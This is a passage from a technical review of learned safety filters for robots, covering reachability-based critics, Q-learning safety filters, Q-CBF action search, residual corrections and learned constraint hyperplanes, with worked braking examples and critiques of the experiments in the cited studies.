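Other forms of discounting keep the sign correct. Ganai and colleagues describe an earlier one which, with the signs used here, is Q(x, u) = min{g(x), γ max Q(x′, u′)}. It gives the first state of the chain a value of −0.13 at γ = 0.9. However, it multiplies margins in the distant future by almost zero, so every state from which the robot can stay safe for ever has a value of zero, and even a tiny error in the network can flip the sign. For problems with a target, *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) defines a value whose sign gives the exact set at any discount rate. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) needs no discount because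 it works backwards over a limited number of steps.

The discount may matter less in practice than how slowly one-step updates propagate information. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained critics for a simulated humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom on flat ground, on rough ground and among flying balls. They raised the discount γ from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. The critics classified as safe 49, 60 and 60 percent of the states from which the robot went on to fail in the three tasks. Removing γ from the one-step update made almost no difference (47 to 60 percent).

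Their own method takes the worst margin that the robot actually met over a random number of further steps, about a hundred on average. Only after those steps does it use the critic's estimate, with a probability that falls as the number of steps grows. With this change, the error rates dropped to 0.2, 6 and 6 percent. All the critics had only 2,000 training steps, so longer training might narrow the gap.

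### A filter from ordinary Q-learning

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, return to the sum of rewards. They choose the rewards so that the sign of the sum separates states from which the robot can stay safe from states in which failure is unavoidable. Developers can then use standard reinforcement learning algorithms with hardly any change. The reward at time step t is

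- l(x), as long as the robot is outside the failure set and stays outside
- −1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)), on the step that takes it into the failure set
- −1, inside the failure set

Here l(x) is the distance to the failure set divided by the largest such distance, so it lies between 0 and 1.

Unusually, the penalty for failure grows with time. Ordinary discounting multiplies a reward at step t by γᵗ, which cancels this growth, so a failure at any step subtracts 1/(1 − γ) from the total discounted to the start of the episode. The safe rewards are at most 1 per step, so their discounted sum before a failure is always less than 1/(1 − γ). Every path that ends in failure therefore has a negative total and every safe path a positive one, which is why the correct threshold is zero.

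For the chain above, using its margins as l and γ = 0.9, the total is 0.7 + 0.54 + 0.405 − 10, or about −8.4. A fixed penalty of 10 would also have outweighed the safe rewards in such a short chain. If the failure were 30 steps away, though, discounting would reduce that penalty to about 0.4, too little to outweigh them.

The filter executes the nominal action if Q(x, u_nominal) is above the threshold and otherwise executes the action with the highest Q. Sue and colleagues prove that with an exact critic this keeps the robot in the maximal safe set. One step of the proof treats the reward for moving from a safe state to an irrecoverable one as negative, but the formula makes it positive. The theorem still holds because the total reward from that transition onwards includes the later penalty and is negative. Episode length is a stricter limitation. At γ = 0.99 the penalty grows from 100 at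 the start to over 15,000 at step 500, so training needs a maximum episode length, and failures that would occur after it don't affect the learned values.

Sue and colleagues offer no guarantee when the critic is inexact, as a learned critic always is. They recommend raising the threshold, because values generally increase with distance from the failure set, so a higher threshold keeps the robot farther from that set. The scale of the threshold depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, no state can have a value above 100.

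The nominal policy and the critic train in the same episodes but use separate data stores. After the robot fails, no more data is added to the critic's store, but the nominal policy keeps learning until the episode ends. An extra training term pulls the critic's value in failure states down to the lowest total that repeated rewards of −1 could give.

The simplest test was a double integrator, the braking robot from the earlier sections with a wall on either side. The robot had to stay within 2 metres of the centre and below 3 m/s, and could accelerate or brake at 2 m/s². For this system one can calculate the maximal safe set. The learned set at a threshold of zero lay entirely inside it, and the set at a threshold of 90 was smaller still.

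The nominal policy's goal lay inside the safe region, so the filter rarely needed to intervene. Sue and colleagues therefore also simulated a Dubins car, which drives at constant speed and can only steer. The car had to stay inside a square 4 metres wide and outside a circle of radius 1 metre at the square's centre. The shortest path to its goal crossed the circle. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

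| Policy | Average return on the task | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy without a filter | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Policy trained with a large failure penalty | −2.1 | 100% |
| Lagrangian relaxation (a constrained method) | 2.8 | 100% |
| Nominal policy with the filter | 7.1 | 100% |

The filtered policy had the highest return of the three that were always safe, though its lead over Lagrangian relaxation is small compared with the spread between runs (standard deviations of 3.4 and 2.3). Its return was only 15 percent of that of the unfiltered nominal policy, which presumably earned much of its return by driving through the circle. The threshold of 67.38 was the best value in a parameter search, so the perfect safety rate is partly due to tuning. Sue and colleagues then applied the same filter to four policies that had not trained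 with it. Three were always safe, including one that chose actions at random, and the fourth had a safety rate of 98.8 percent.

The physical experiment used a soft silicone limb, which bends when an electric current heats one of four metal coils and straightens only as the coil cools. Because nobody had workable equations for the limb, Sue and colleagues trained a simulator on recordings of its random movements. The simulator's predictions were off by about 15 degrees, half of the 30 degrees that the limb was allowed to bend. They trained the critic in this simulator and ran it on the real limb during a fixed 33-second sequence of commands meant to trace a diamond. The filter kept the limb inside the limit, but only with the threshold at 90, which made it very conservative. The experiment shows that a high threshold can compensate for a large simulator error on a slow system with four possible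 actions. It provides little evidence of how much of the task a faster system could still complete.

### Critics that predict the probability of failure

Sue and colleagues took the idea of a safety critic from methods that predict the probability of failure. SQRL (Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning, 2020) first trains a critic to predict the probability of future failure, then uses it to constrain the policy while the policy learns a new task. Recovery RL (2021) adds a separate fallback policy, called the recovery policy.

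A critic of this kind learns from yes-or-no labels. Its value is 1 in a failure state and elsewhere γ times the expected value at the next step. In the chain, the first state is four steps from certain failure, but with γ = 0.9 its value is only 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. If the failure were 50 steps away, the value would be half a percent. The labels also don't record near misses, so a robot that passes one centimetre from an obstacle gets the same label as one that passes a metre away.

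Critics trained on margins use the information that yes-or-no labels leave out, and they have largely replaced critics trained on those labels where the designer can write down a margin. The mathematical change is small. Ganai and colleagues point out that if yes-or-no labels replace the margin, the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues becomes identical to the earlier discounted form, and in a system without randomness both are then the failure-probability equation.

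When the same action can lead to different states, the safety Bellman equation yields something like an average of worst margins, which Ganai and colleagues consider of little use for constraints that must always hold. They describe a later function that gives the probability of ever entering the failure set under the policy that minimises that probability. Methods from 2026 also use probabilities. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) discounts a safety value in a way that keeps it a probability. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the discounted probability of reaching a known safe set without a violation on the way. Under a given policy, discounting does not change which states have a positive probability of doing so.

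### The best fallback or the nominal policy

Because the safety Bellman equation takes the maximum over u′, the critic predicts what happens if the robot takes action u now and the safest action at every later step. If the algorithm replaces the maximum with the nominal policy's next action, the critic predicts what happens if the robot takes u and then follows the nominal policy.

If the robot is approaching a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at up to 2 m/s², the best fallback needs 0.25 metres to stop. A nominal policy that always brakes at 1 m/s² needs 0.5 metres. A nominal policy that never brakes will hit the wall from any distance, so every state in which the robot is moving towards the wall has a negative value under that policy.

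In all these cases, the states with non-negative value form a controlled-invariant set, because the robot stays inside the set if it follows the policy in question. Only the value under the best fallback gives the maximal safe set, which Ganai and colleagues describe as the union of the safe sets of all policies. A critic for the nominal policy can still serve as an alarm, and Chen and colleagues use theirs to predict falls. But a filter based on such a critic flags states from which a better controller could easily recover, and the critic goes out of date when developers retrain or replace the policy.

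*Model Free Barrier Functions via Implicit Evading Maneuvers* (Squires, Konda and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the choice of fallback matters for two aircraft. If the fallback is to fly straight on, two aircraft pointing at each other count as unsafe however far apart they are. A constant turn avoids this problem, but it can trigger the filter for two aircraft that would have passed each other at many times the minimum distance, because turning would bring them together. The filter then changes their course so much that they pass with barely more than the minimum.

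Squires and colleagues build a barrier function without a model. They start the aircraft in many states, let a chosen manoeuvre run, record the smallest margin in each run and fit a function to these margins. The filter based on this function then serves as the manoeuvre for the next round. They prove that the safe set never shrinks from one round to the next if the fitted function is exact, but the strict guarantee is lost when there are fitting errors.

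Q-learning can estimate the best-fallback value even from data produced by an unsafe nominal policy, because it takes the maximum over all actions, including those the robot did not take. The multi-step targets of Chen and colleagues are harder to combine with this approach because they use the margins recorded after each state. If the robot went on to crash when braking would have saved it, a safe state gets a negative target.

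### Where the failures come from

A critic can learn negative values only from data that contain failures. If the recorded chain had stopped at the margin of 0.3, no state in it would have a value below 0.3. A critic trained without unsafe states tends to predict that everything is safe, so Squires and colleagues draw starting states from the whole state space, including unsafe ones. A good nominal policy seldom fails, which makes failure data scarcer. Chen and colleagues begin each simulated episode with a random disturbance that drives the humanoid towards a fall or a collision.

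Most of these failures happen in a simulator. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues define the margin as 0.3 metres minus the distance between the object and the base of the hand, so it is negative once the object has fallen. Their simulated hands start from random grasps at random wrist angles, and the simulator pushes the object and varies the friction. If the object falls, the episode ends and the hand starts again with another grasp.

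A digital twin is a simulator fitted to one particular machine. Chuang and colleagues partly fitted their simulator to a real hand. They measured a single motor on a test bench, fitted a motor model to the data and used it for all sixteen joints. They also played the same movements on the real hand and in the simulator to find the delays in the hand's sensors and commands. The simulator for the soft limb was built from recorded movements alone and was much less accurate.

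Simulated failures are only as realistic as the simulator. Chen and colleagues tested their simulation-trained critics on a real humanoid robot, which they pushed and threw balls at. On flat ground, the best critic misclassified 0.2 percent of failing states as safe in simulation and 20 percent on the robot. In the ball task, the share rose from 6 to 31 percent. Developers therefore have to measure a critic's errors on the real robot. Statistical tests exist for this, but they also need some real failures.

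## Choosing the replacement action

A safety critic scores the action that the nominal policy proposes. If the score is too low, the filter needs another action, which the critic does not supply by itself. The filter can hand control to a fallback policy, search for the nearest action with an acceptable score, add a correction learned by a second network, or sample several actions from the nominal policy and execute the one with the highest score. Switching to a fallback only requires the critic to judge the proposed action correctly. Searching and ranking also require it to compare different actions in the same state, and a critic that detects danger well can still make these comparisons poorly.

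### Switching to a fallback policy

Developers often train a fallback policy together with the critic, by rewarding a second network for producing actions with a high Q. The switching rule takes very little computation. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the rule to a Unitree G1 humanoid. The filter runs on a separate graphics card, and the robot's own walking controller carries out the commands.

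A least-restrictive switch intervenes late, which is a weakness when the critic is learned. At 1 m/s, the braking robot has to start braking 0.25 m from the wall. If an overly optimistic critic makes it brake one centimetre too late, the robot hits the wall at 0.2 m/s.

The fallback also ignores the task. It brakes fully even where slight braking would do, and the filter can chatter between the two controllers.

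### Searching for the nearest action the critic accepts

*Safety with Agency* replaces the switch with a search. The filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_nominal‖² over the available actions u

subject to Q(x, u) ≥ β(V(x))

where V(x) is the score of the safest action in state x, and β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. A critic used in this way is called a Q-CBF, because it acts as a control barrier function of state and action together. The simplest β multiplies V by a constant between 0 and 1, and from here on β stands for that constant.

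If the braking robot is 0.5 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, it would have 0.25 m left after an emergency stop, so V = 0.25. Holding its speed for one 0.1-second step would reduce V to 0.15. A switching filter allows that because V stays positive. A Q-CBF filter with β = 0.8 requires V to be at least 0.20 after the step, so it brakes at about 0.95 m/s². With β = 0.6, it would require 0.15, and the robot could hold its speed for one more step. A high β therefore produces early, gentle braking, much as a low α does in an ordinary CBF filter.

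*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* proves that this keeps the robot in the maximal safe set if Q and V are exact. The safest action scores V(x), which is at least β(V(x)), so at least one action always satisfies the constraint. Any such action leads to a state whose value is at least β(V(x)) and therefore nonnegative, so the same argument applies at the next step.

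Finding the action is harder than solving the quadratic program of an ordinary CBF filter, because a neural network's output can depend on u in any way. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) takes a fixed number of gradient steps from the proposed action and uses a learned fallback if none of them reaches an acceptable action. Searching only the straight line between the proposed action and the fallback's action takes less computation. That line contains an acceptable action whenever the fallback's action is acceptable, but in a robot with many joints it leaves out nearly all the alternatives.

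A search can also find actions that the networks evaluate incorrectly. The robust version of the Q-CBF uses a critic Q(x, u, d) that takes a disturbance d, such as a push, as an input, and it requires the constraint to hold for the worst d. Searching for the worst push for each candidate action would take too long, so another network predicts it. Adversarial training first produces a network that is trained to push against one controller. For other actions, it may predict a nearly harmless push, and the filter would then accept a dangerous action. *Synthesis and Deployment* therefore trains the network again on actions from many controllers.

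The test used a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 action dimensions and a 36-dimensional state. The nominal policy walked the robot across the map while an adversary pushed its torso with up to 50 newtons, and a trial failed if any monitored corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. Over 50 trials, the safety rate was 16 percent without a filter, 38 percent with a switching filter and 100 percent with the Q-CBF. The switching filter often chattered so much that the robot made no real progress, whereas the Q-CBF changed the actions less and the robot kept walking. The comparison favours the Q-CBF, though, because its filter predicted pushes using the same network that pushed the robot.

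Safety rates were lower when Wu and colleagues used a Q-CBF in a simulated game between two of these robots. Each robot had to reach the other's end of a small field and lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Adding the filter to four policies that had trained without it raised their safety rates from 65–84 percent to 84–92 percent. In a version with one attacker and one defender, the filtered policies reached only 69–77 percent, and one of the four did not improve. The search is fast enough for a real robot. Wu and colleagues ran the filter 50 times a second on a Go2's onboard computer, using a policy that had trained with the filter. Playing against a human opponent, the robot avoided violations in 8 of 10 rounds as attacker and 9 of 10 as defender.

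Small corrections matter most when the nominal controller is a person. *Safety with Agency* trained its critic in a racing simulator and tested the filter with 83 human drivers. The drivers felt more in control and more comfortable with the Q-CBF than with a conventional filter, and the Q-CBF was at least as robust. According to Princeton University's AI blog, the corrections are small at first and become firmer near the point of no return.

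### When the critic gives the search no direction

A gradient search depends on how the score changes with the action. If the score is low and nearly constant around the proposed action, the filter can reject that action but has no useful gradient for finding a better one.

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) uses a critic designed for this problem. The nominal policy controls a Franka arm and was trained on 45 human demonstrations per task. One task is to pick a particular sweet out of a cluttered workspace, and the other is to move an object into a bowl. Failure here means failing at the task, for instance by missing the grasp, so a working filter should raise the success rate directly.

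Three criteria, each scored from 0 to 1, replace a hand-written safety margin:

- Visibility is high when the points of the target object lie near the centre of the camera image. A point in the exact centre scores 1 and a point halfway along an edge scores 0.
- Recognisability is high when the policy's internal encoding of the image resembles its encodings of the demonstration images.
- Graspability is high when the gripper's pose after the action is close to a good grasp of the object.

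A small network called WeightNet combines the scores into

h(x, u) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ − τ

The threshold τ is learned, and the weights change with the state because the gripper inevitably blocks the camera's view as it closes on the object, when low visibility is harmless. With equal weights, h classified all 152 successful rollouts in a test as unsafe. WeightNet classified all 152 correctly, along with 116 of 118 failures. Its training set also had 152 successful and 118 failed rollouts, so these are probably scores on its training data.

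The value of h describes one step. To look further ahead, Ahmed and Begum use a minimum backup, a variant of the safety Bellman equation:

Q(x, u) = min{ h(x, u), γ Q(x′, π(x′)) }

Here π is the nominal policy, γ is 0.99, and the recursion starts at the end of the rollout with +1 for success and −1 for failure. Suppose h is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in the last three steps. If the task then succeeds, the three training targets are about 0.196, 0.198 and 0.2. If it fails, they are about −0.97, −0.98 and −0.99, even though h was positive at all three steps. Because the equation contains π, the critic evaluates action u as if the nominal policy takes over afterwards, which suits a filter that intervenes briefly and hands back control.

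The failures come from a digital twin, built in about 20 minutes from 100 photographs of the scene. Ahmed and Begum moved the objects up to 5 cm, rotated them up to 30 degrees and disturbed the policy's actions. About 40 percent of the roughly 500 rollouts per task failed. The twin reproduces what the camera sees but does not simulate contact, and it predicted success for 8 percent of the grasps that failed in reality.

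Training on these targets alone leaves the critic nearly flat with respect to the action. Ahmed and Begum therefore add a term to the training loss that shapes the landscape around actions from successful rollouts:

max{ 0, Q(x, u) − (1 − c‖u − u*‖) }

Here u* is the successful action, u is a randomly altered version of it, and c sets the steepness of a cone with its tip at u*. The term penalises the critic whenever its score rises above this cone, so scores should fall as actions move away from u*. A separate constraint on the network's weights limits how fast the score can change, which prevents erratic corrections.

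At runtime, the filter passes any action with Q ≥ 0. Otherwise it repeats the step

u ← u + 0.05 ∇Q/‖∇Q‖

where ∇Q is the gradient with respect to the action. After each step it clips the result to the robot's limits, and it stops when Q reaches zero or after ten steps. An ablation started the search from 200 unsafe states, with a larger step of 0.2 and up to 200 steps:

| Critic | Average slope | Searches that succeeded | Average steps |
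|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum backup only | 0.036 | 20% | 170 |
| With the smoothness constraint | 0.041 | 35% | 67 |
| With the shaping term as well | 0.802 | 100% | 2 |

The difference comes from the slopes. Ten steps of 0.05 raise the score by less than 0.02 at a slope of 0.036, but by 0.4 at a slope of 0.8.

The main experiment covered two tasks, with 200 simulated and 50 real episodes per condition. The nominal policy succeeded in 20 to 25 percent of episodes alone and in all of them with the filter, which needed fewer than one recovery per episode on average. Some of the baseline figures cannot come from the stated number of episodes, since 25.0 percent of 50 is 12.5 and 23.3 percent of 200 is 46.6, but the improvement is far too large for this to matter. A more important limitation is that the perturbations stayed within the ranges the critic had seen in training. Ahmed and Begum say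 that its predictions become unreliable beyond those ranges.

They also compared the critic with a learned barrier classifier that had the same network architecture but was trained only to label each step as safe or unsafe. The classifier detected danger very well, with an AUROC of 0.987. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen dangerous case as more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance. But 97.4 percent of the classifier's gradients in the unsafe region were almost zero, compared with 1.1 percent for TAIL-Safe. Searches using the classifier recovered a safe action only 6.9 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for TAIL-Safe.

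The recovery figures are weaker evidence than they seem. A recovery counts as successful if the new action has a positive score under an "oracle Q". Ahmed and Begum never define this oracle, but their appendix calls it "our oracle Q" and describes no separate critic or simulator, so it is most likely TAIL-Safe's own critic. In that case the test is circular, because TAIL-Safe changes an action until its critic's score is no longer negative. It would score close to 100 percent by construction, and the 6.9 percent would measure how often the classifier's search finds an action that TAIL-Safe's critic scores as positive. The ablation may have the same flaw.

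Neither the proportion of flat gradients nor the results on the robot depend on the oracle. Together they are good evidence that TAIL-Safe's corrections work in these two tasks. They do not show that the classifier's corrections would have failed, because nobody ran the classifier on the robot.

### Adding a learned correction

Another approach is to train a network to produce the correction. ResSafe, which Qu, Zhang and colleagues introduced for humanoid robots in 2026, adds a residual δ to every nominal action, so it needs no rule for when to intervene. The network observes the nominal action and learns δ by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 − λ‖δ‖² for every step before a failure. Summing the rewards suits safety here because each episode ends at the first failure, so the total is highest when small corrections keep the robot safe for a long time.

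This reward becomes negative when the corrections are large, and a network that keeps collecting negative rewards does best by failing quickly. ResSafe prevents that with a large penalty for failure. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, which adapts the method to a 16-joint robot hand, instead uses a reward that stays between 0 and 1:

r = 1/(1 + w‖δ‖²/16)

The weight w sets how much a correction reduces the reward. At w = 0.5, changing every joint's action by a fifth of its limit reduces the reward for that step by 2 percent. Changing every joint's action by its full limit reduces it by a third, while dropping the object forfeits all future rewards. During training, w varies between 0 and 2 and the network receives it as an input, so an operator can later adjust how strongly the filter intervenes without retraining it.

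The hand has to move an object into a series of target poses without dropping it. Chuang and colleagues compared the filters in simulation using a rubber duck, with 50 goals in each of 1,024 environments. The Q-CBF settings differ in β and in how pessimistically the filter interprets the critic's predictions.

| Filter | Goals reached | Goals with a drop | Average time to first drop | Average change of action |
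|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% | 154 s | – |
| ResSafe, w = 0.5 | 91.3% | 4.5% | 266 s | 15.3% |
| Q-CBF, mildest setting shown | 87.4% | 6.6% | 185 s | 10.8% |
| Q-CBF, strictest setting shown | 82.0% | 4.8% | 230 s | 17.2% |
| Least-restrictive switch | 79.3% | 8.2% | 154 s | 16.5% |

The switch changed the actions about as much as ResSafe did but prevented hardly any drops. Chuang and colleagues observed that an object in a seemingly stable grasp can slip after a barely visible finger movement. A critic can detect little before such a slip, so a filter that waits for the critic's warning acts too late. A residual can make every grasp slightly firmer, so it doesn't need to predict which one will slip.

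The size of ResSafe's lead is uncertain. Chuang and colleagues trained the residual three times per object and kept the run that reached the most goals. In an ablation on the same duck with the same w, three runs reached an average of 80.4 percent of goals, well below the 91.3 percent in the table and slightly below the strictest Q-CBF setting. The comparison also covers only one object.

Chuang and colleagues tested only ResSafe on the real hand, with four objects and six wrist orientations. When the nominal policy received the object's pose from motion-capture cameras, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 goals. It also reduced the proportion of goals reached from 95.2 to 91.5 percent, and from 75.6 to 67.2 percent with stricter tolerances. When the policy used only a depth camera on the wrist, the filter reduced drops from 88 to 46 and goals reached from 71.8 to 66.7 percent.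 Of the remaining 46 drops, 40 involved a wineglass, which the hand dropped 51 times without the filter. Errors in locating the glass from the camera may explain this. With the other three objects, the filter reduced drops from 37 to 6.

The filter doesn't receive the goal, so it cannot distinguish a risky movement that the task needs from an unnecessary one. When the arm swung around while the hand turned an object, the filter increased the number of drop-free trials from 32 to 38 out of 40. But in 3 of 10 trials with a lightbulb held high above the palm, it kept the bulb in the hand by stopping the rotation. It also did worse in scripted tasks that neither network had trained for. The hand stood a duck upright in 7 of 10 attempts without the filter and in 3 of 10 with it.

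### Ranking actions that the policy proposes

Many VLA policies generate actions by random sampling, so a policy can produce several different actions in the same state. A filter can score them all and execute the safest. This seems attractive because every candidate comes from a policy trained to do the task.

In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) examined whether learned models can choose the replacement action. The nominal policies perform simulated household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Each policy proposes a chunk of ten actions, which covers half a second of movement, and the robot executes five of them before the policy proposes again. An episode is unsafe if the robot moves an uninvolved object by more than 5 mm, exerts more than 200 newtons, collides with itself or tilts a carried object too far.

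Bolla first gave the filter a perfect predictor, an exact copy of the simulator. The filter runs the policy's first proposal in the copy and executes it if no violation occurs. Otherwise it simulates 15 more proposals and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also simulates two fallback motions. Both lift the gripper by about 2 cm, and one also moves it away from the nearest object not involved in the task. This filter raised the safety rate by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points for three VLA policies on LIBERO and for one of them, π0.5, on the harder LIBERO-Plus.

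Bolla then trained six critics to predict violations from the simulator's labels. Five of them received the proposed actions as input, and their AUROC over all test decisions was between 0.778 and 0.864, which would normally count as good detection. The sixth received only the state and scored 0.864, matching the best of the others. The critics had therefore mostly learned how dangerous the situation was, regardless of the robot's next action. A filter has to choose between actions in the same situation, and in that comparison the five critics had an AUROC of only 0.551 to 0.560. When the first proposal was unsafe but at least one other was safe, the best critic picked a safe one 56 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for a random choice.

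The training data partly explain this. A critic can learn to rank only from contested decisions, in which some proposals are safe and others are not. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions, or 3.6 percent, were contested. In the rest, all 16 proposals had the same label, so a critic could predict the label perfectly without using the action. Training the critics explicitly to rank did not help, nor did giving the contested decisions more weight. Using all the contested decisions instead of a quarter of them improved the ranking slightly, so adding new ones might help more.

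Models that predict the future instead of a score did no better. A learned dynamics model reached 0.571 within a decision, and a world model based on image features was at chance. Even small errors in object positions can prevent a filter from choosing a safe alternative. Bolla shifted the objects in the exact simulator by random amounts, with a median of 2.35 mm, and tested decisions in which the first proposal was unsafe. The simulator still recognised unsafe first proposals with an AUROC of 0.95, but it picked a safe alternative in only 61 percent of decisions, down from 100 percent.

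For π0.5, ranking also contributes less to safety than fallbacks do. In 43 to 44 percent of the decisions where the policy's first proposal was unsafe, none of 64 samples was safe, so the filter needed a fallback. When Bolla tested the two components separately, ranking without fallbacks achieved a safety rate 5.8 points below the full filter's on LIBERO-Spatial and 9.5 points below on LIBERO-10. Fallbacks without ranking came within 0.8 and 3.5 points of the full filter, respectively.

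Switching to a fallback, the oldest rule, accounted for most of the filter's effect here, although it performed poorly on the walking robot and the hand. It probably helps that Bolla's filter executes a fallback only after an exact simulation has shown it to be safer, and that an arm can usually lift its gripper and pause. A robot being pushed over or a hand losing its grip has no such harmless option.

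The filter lowered π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-10 from 88 to 83 percent. Without ranking, the rate would have fallen by 7 points instead of 5. The filter raised the safety rate from 70.5 to 94.0 percent and the safe-success rate from 62.0 to 81.5 percent, but it is much too slow for a real robot on the computer Bolla used. The robot executes each decision in 0.25 seconds, while checking a safe proposal took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds on average and finding an alternative to an unsafe one took 5 to 8 seconds.

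### Why both studies can be right

TAIL-Safe's critic guided a robot to the right action almost every time, while Bolla's critics could barely distinguish good actions from bad ones. The two studies agree on detection. The barrier classifier with flat gradients and the critic that took only the state as input could both detect danger, but neither could identify which action would avoid it. Training on "safe" and "unsafe" labels doesn't force a network to use the action when the state is enough to predict the label.

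TAIL-Safe gets its information about actions from an assumption built into the training. Its shaping term trains the critic to score actions from successful rollouts above neighbouring actions, whether or not those neighbours were ever tried. This assumption is reasonable when the test situations resemble the successful rollouts. Bolla's critics had to learn the differences between actions from their outcomes, and very few of their training decisions contained any such differences.

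The kinds of failure also differ. A robot that misses a grasp or picks the wrong sweet is usually off by centimetres, and moving towards a familiar action is likely to help. Whether a gripper pushes a neighbouring bowl by 4 mm or 6 mm depends on details of contact that the critic would have to predict almost exactly.

A gradient step can also reach actions that the policy would never propose. Bolla found that this matters at 171 decisions where all 64 sampled actions had been unsafe. Small systematic changes to the first proposal produced a safe action in 76.6 percent of these cases, while another 64 samples did so in only 6.4 percent. However, the safety rate did not rise when these changes replaced the fallback motions during whole episodes.

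Neither study shows whether a shaped critic can rank similar actions by their real consequences. Ahmed and Begum did not compare their critic's rankings within a state with the actions' actual outcomes, and Bolla did not train a critic with a shaping term. A simulator that can return to a saved state would make the test easy to run, since it can try every candidate action from the same starting point.

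## Learned filters that keep the form of an optimisation problem

A Q-CBF filter searches for an action using a critic whose score can depend on the action in any way, so the search can be slow and may fail. Some developers therefore restrict the form of the learned constraint. The filter then only has to solve a small, standard optimisation problem at each step, as a CBF filter does.

### Learning the boundary between safe and unsafe actions

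At runtime, a CBF filter uses its dynamics model and barrier function only to produce a constraint on the action. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, the constraint has the form

p(x) · u ≥ q(x)

where p(x) is a vector with one entry per action dimension and q(x) is a number. Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, train a neural network to output p and q directly. For the braking robot, these amount to a single cap on acceleration. For a car that steers and accelerates, they describe a straight line that separates permitted from forbidden combinations of the two.

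Without limits on the action, the nearest permitted action has a simple formula:

u = u_nominal + p · max{0, q − p · u_nominal}/‖p‖²

The correction is zero if the nominal action satisfies the constraint, and otherwise just large enough to reach the boundary. With motor limits, the problem is a quadratic program. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses a correction formula of this kind for a simulated four-legged robot. A critic predicts whether the robot will complete a fixed number of future time steps without failing. The method combines the predictions of several such critics, and their disagreement determines how far the filter may relax the constraint.

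Corrections of this kind are smoother than switching because the boundary of the permitted actions moves gradually with the state. Suppose the braking robot approaches the wall at 1 m/s and its nominal policy commands zero acceleration. A least-restrictive switch changes the command from 0 to −2 m/s² at 0.25 m from the wall. The CBF filter with α = 2 caps the acceleration at 4d − 3, so each centimetre closer to the wall lowers the cap by only 0.04 m/s². Lavanakul and colleagues prove more generally that the filtered action is Lipschitz continuous if the nominal policy, p and q are all Lipschitz continuous and the constraint always leaves some room inside the motor limits.

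The learned functions also have to be smooth. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* proves that, under mild conditions, the bound on the safety value's steepness is proportional to the steepness of the safety margin. If the margin comes from a classifier that jumps between "safe" and "failed", the value is nearly flat until just before failure. The paper therefore penalises steep gradients when training the margin, and trains the critic on actions from both the nominal and fallback policies. On a real arm that had to lift an open bag without spilling its contents, this raised the safe-success rate from 38 percent with a switching filter to 80 percent. Some of that gain may come from the better critic rather than the optimisation.

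Lavanakul and colleagues offer two ways to learn the hyperplane. The supervised method needs a known controlled-invariant set. It tries random actions from states in the set, holds each action for a short time, and labels it safe if the system is still in the set afterwards and unsafe if not. If the braking robot is 0.30 m from the wall at 1 m/s and holds each action for 0.1 seconds, accelerations above about −0.95 m/s² are labelled unsafe, and the network learns to cap acceleration there. A longer holding time makes the filter intervene earlier, but if it is too long, the filter may permit no action.

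The second method uses reinforcement learning and needs no such set. The network outputs a hyperplane, the system takes a random action from the permitted side, and the network receives a reward if the next state is not a failure. In a cart-pole simulation, where a cart balances a hinged pole, policies trained with the supervised filter never violated the constraint, and those trained with the reinforcement learning filter rarely did. On a simulated running robot with 16 state variables, only the second method was practical. It allowed about as many violations as a standard constrained learning method, partly because the robot's policy visited states unlike those the filter was trained on.

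### Deep QP Safety Filter

Kim and Kim argue that rewarding survival alone may make the hyperplane too conservative. Their Deep QP Safety Filter derives it from the reachability value V, whose non-negative states form the maximal safe set. One network learns V(x) and another learns V̇(x, u), the rate at which V changes under action u. The filter then solves the usual CBF program with a learned constraint:

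V̇(x, u) ≥ −αV(x)

The second network has a fixed structure:

V̇(x, u) = p(x) · u − max over u′ of p(x) · u′ + m(x)

The term p(x) measures how strongly each part of the action affects safety, and m(x) is the rate at which the safety margin changes under the safest action. For the braking robot at 1 m/s, p is −0.5, because each extra 1 m/s² of acceleration makes the stopping margin shrink 0.5 m/s faster. Under full braking the margin stays constant, so m is zero. Substituting these numbers gives the same cap as the model-based filter, although the network never receives the braking strength as an input.

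The training data are transitions at a fixed time interval δt, so dividing the change in V across a transition by δt shows how fast V was changing. Both networks learn from Bellman updates with a continuous-time discount rate λ. Kim and Kim prove that each update is a contraction with factor e^(−λδt), which plays the role of γ. During training they lower λ so that this factor rises from about 0.905 to 0.9999.

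They conclude that "in the exact setting" the critic converges to the viscosity solution and its derivative. A viscosity solution is a generalised solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation that may have kinks, as the true V often does. The theorems behind this conclusion assume exact updates of whole functions, without neural network errors. They also assume that the action enters the dynamics linearly and that the discounted value is differentiable, which is hard to reconcile with V often having kinks.

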